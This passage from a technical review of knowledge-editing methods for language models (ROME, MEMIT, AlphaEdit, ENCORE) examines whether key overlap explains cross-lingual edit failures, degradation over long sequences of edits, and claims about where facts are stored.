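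They then fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 to bring the representations of translated facts closer together. The table gives results for ROME edits made in English in layer 20 and tested in the other language. Success means the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Language | Overlap before | Overlap after | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.62 | 61.17 |
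| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.61 | 50.19 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.70 | 59.22 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.59 | 39.51 |

The English and Hindi keys for one fact had an overlap of 0.025 before fine-tuning, while the keys for Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 had an overlap of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. These measurements come from different models and layers, but they suggest that overlap can depend much more on how a subject is written than on what it means.

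A large increase in overlap also had no consistent effect on success. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the residuals. They took the residual that a direct edit in the other language would write and split it into a part parallel to the English residual and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was about 0.9 times as long as the English residual, and an English edit can't supply it even if the keys are identical.

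This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gradient descent finds one value that produces the right answer, but other values may work too, so a mismatch with that value needn't make the edit fail. The mismatch correlated only weakly with the loss of success, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.22. The success scores are also hard to interpret, because the same ROME edits scored 50.78 on the English prompts, compared with 72.62 for German.

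For batches, Verma and colleagues compared the overlaps between different facts with the overlap between each fact and its own translation. Calculated over the whole batch, the first was 4 to 5 times the second for German and 8 to 20 times for Hindi and Urdu. In a MEMIT batch, a translated prompt therefore receives more of the other facts' residuals than of its own. The ratio grows with batch size even if every overlap stays the same, because n facts have n(n − 1) overlaps with each other and only n with their own translations.

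### Does overlap cause long runs of edits to fail?

Hu and colleagues start from sequential ROME, where each edit adds a share of its residual at every overlapping key. They argue that editing therefore leaves other facts intact only if all the overlaps are zero. Every model they examined has nonzero overlaps, so they conclude that lossless editing is impossible and that the interference eventually destroys the model.

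They connect key overlap to superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. They argue that if facts are stored this way, the small overlaps result from limited capacity, and editing reveals them.

ROME does spread its edits in this way, but the conclusion doesn't extend to other update rules. A joint solution removes all crosstalk among linearly independent keys, and the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit still recalled most of its facts after 10,000 edits. An editor can therefore keep earlier edits even when they overlap with later ones, though separating close keys can greatly increase the damage to everything else.

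When C is invertible, no direction is orthogonal to every preserved key, so every nonzero update changes the output for at least one of them, whichever rule produced the update.

Hu and colleagues' condition for lossless editing has the same problem. It requires the edited key to be perpendicular in whitened space to every preserved key. If C is invertible, only k = 0 meets this condition, with or without superposition. The important questions are how much an edit changes the outputs for preserved keys and whether that change alters the model's answers.

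Some subjects' keys must also overlap once there are more than d_k subjects, because no more than d_k nonzero keys can be mutually perpendicular. CounterFact has more subjects than GPT-J or GPT-2 XL has key dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard inequality, gives the minimum overlap. If the whitened keys have equal lengths, 20,391 of them in GPT-2 XL must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0104, compared with 0.0125 for random directions. The bound supports Hu and colleagues' claim that overlap is universal. It also means we can learn little about how training arranged the facts just from finding nonzero overlaps.

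Hu and colleagues also state that interference accumulates linearly and tends to infinity. But they measured a mean overlap of about zero, which would make interference grow only in proportion to √n unless the edits shared a component. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) proposes such a component. It splits each edit's gradients into an average and a remainder, and shows that the averages make even unrelated edits interfere along the same direction. Normalising the gradients removes this component. If this explanation is right, a weak shared direction does more harm over a long run of edits than a few pairs of similar names.

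Measurements in a multimodal model suggest that the editor itself can create such a direction. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) compared successive updates by the entries they changed most. Early edits changed many different entries, while later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction. This overlap is between updates rather than keys, but if it grows during editing, it can't simply reflect how the original model stored its facts.

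Hu and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from editing GPT-J with ROME until it forgot unrelated facts. Its confidence in those facts fell as the edits accumulated. But the experiment didn't vary the overlap, so it can't separate the effect of overlap from the effects of sequential ROME's other problems, such as the mixed keys in its original code and values computed on an already damaged model. A stronger test would edit the same number of facts from two sets with equally long residuals, one with small whitened overlaps and one with large ones.

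Other studies have found causes that Hu and colleagues' account leaves out:

- Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, blame overfitting to the edited facts and excessive growth of the edited matrix. Their editor, ENCORE, stops the search for each value early and limits the growth. It made up to 10,000 sequential edits without lowering the model's performance on other tasks.
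- *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces the error at an edited fact to two factors, the response of other edits to its key and the overlap between the output vectors those edits write. AlphaEdit still degrades over long sequences, which the paper takes as evidence that reducing the response to the key isn't enough.
- *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) finds that MEMIT's edit vectors stay close to a subspace of general meaning that many facts share. Its own editor pushes them away from that subspace. In a batch of 1,000 zsRE edits, removing this part of the method lowered success on both the edited prompts and their rephrasings.

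ENCORE is the clearest evidence that key overlap alone doesn't determine when editing fails. Neither of its two changes makes the subjects' keys in the original model more orthogonal, yet limiting the growth of the matrix still helps substantially. Overlap does contribute, because it determines how much of each oversized residual reaches other facts. The evidence supports calling it one cause among several, and the main cause only when facts share a key or nearly do.

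### From a gap to a claim about storage

The gap between the sum of separate edits and the joint solution comes from the overlap matrix G = K^T C^(-1) K and the residuals R. G doesn't depend on W0, the matrix being edited, because W0's inputs determine both K and C, and those inputs come from earlier parts of the network. Replacing W0 with random numbers would erase whatever facts it held but leave every overlap coefficient in that layer unchanged.

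The residuals depend on W0, but also on the new value that gradient descent found for the requested fact, which is usually false. A large gap may therefore reflect the requested edits more than the original facts.

Key overlap limits how the matrix can be changed, because an update can treat two overlapping inputs independently only by doing more damage to the outputs for other inputs. Overlap is useful to know about before making an edit, but it reflects how the layer encodes its inputs and doesn't show whether the model learned the two facts together.

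A successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared edit success with the results of causal tracing, the method of adding noise and restoring states that Meng and colleagues used to choose which layers to edit. In two language models, the two were essentially unrelated. The relationship was strongest for Fact Forcing, one of four editing variants that the study introduced to try to reconnect them. Causal tracing may be a poor measure of where a fact is stored, in which case the result doesn't show that editing works away from the stored fact. Even then, it removes the main evidence that editing and storage happen in the same layer.

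*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) made a stricter comparison, using truthfulness instead of facts and attention heads instead of MLPs. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, a standard method selected 16 that seemed to encode truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads worked much better than the same edits to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where a single edit was about as effective as tuning the corresponding output matrices throughout the model. The selection method had not identified any of these five as promising.

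ROME also optimises the vector it writes, so a similar result is plausible for facts. If the optimisation can find a value that makes later layers produce "Paris", the edit can succeed in any layer where the subject has a distinctive key, whether or not that layer stored the original answer.

Measuring key overlap could still help show what the model learned if the measurement controlled for spelling and architecture. In the layers that editing methods change, one could compare Mayakovsky and Bukovsky with invented names that end in the same token, then repeat the measurement in an untrained copy of the model. Overlap that appeared only in the trained model, and only between people with related facts, would show that training had brought their representations closer together. This result would still describe only the inputs to W0. Finding out what W0 does with them would require a different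 experiment.
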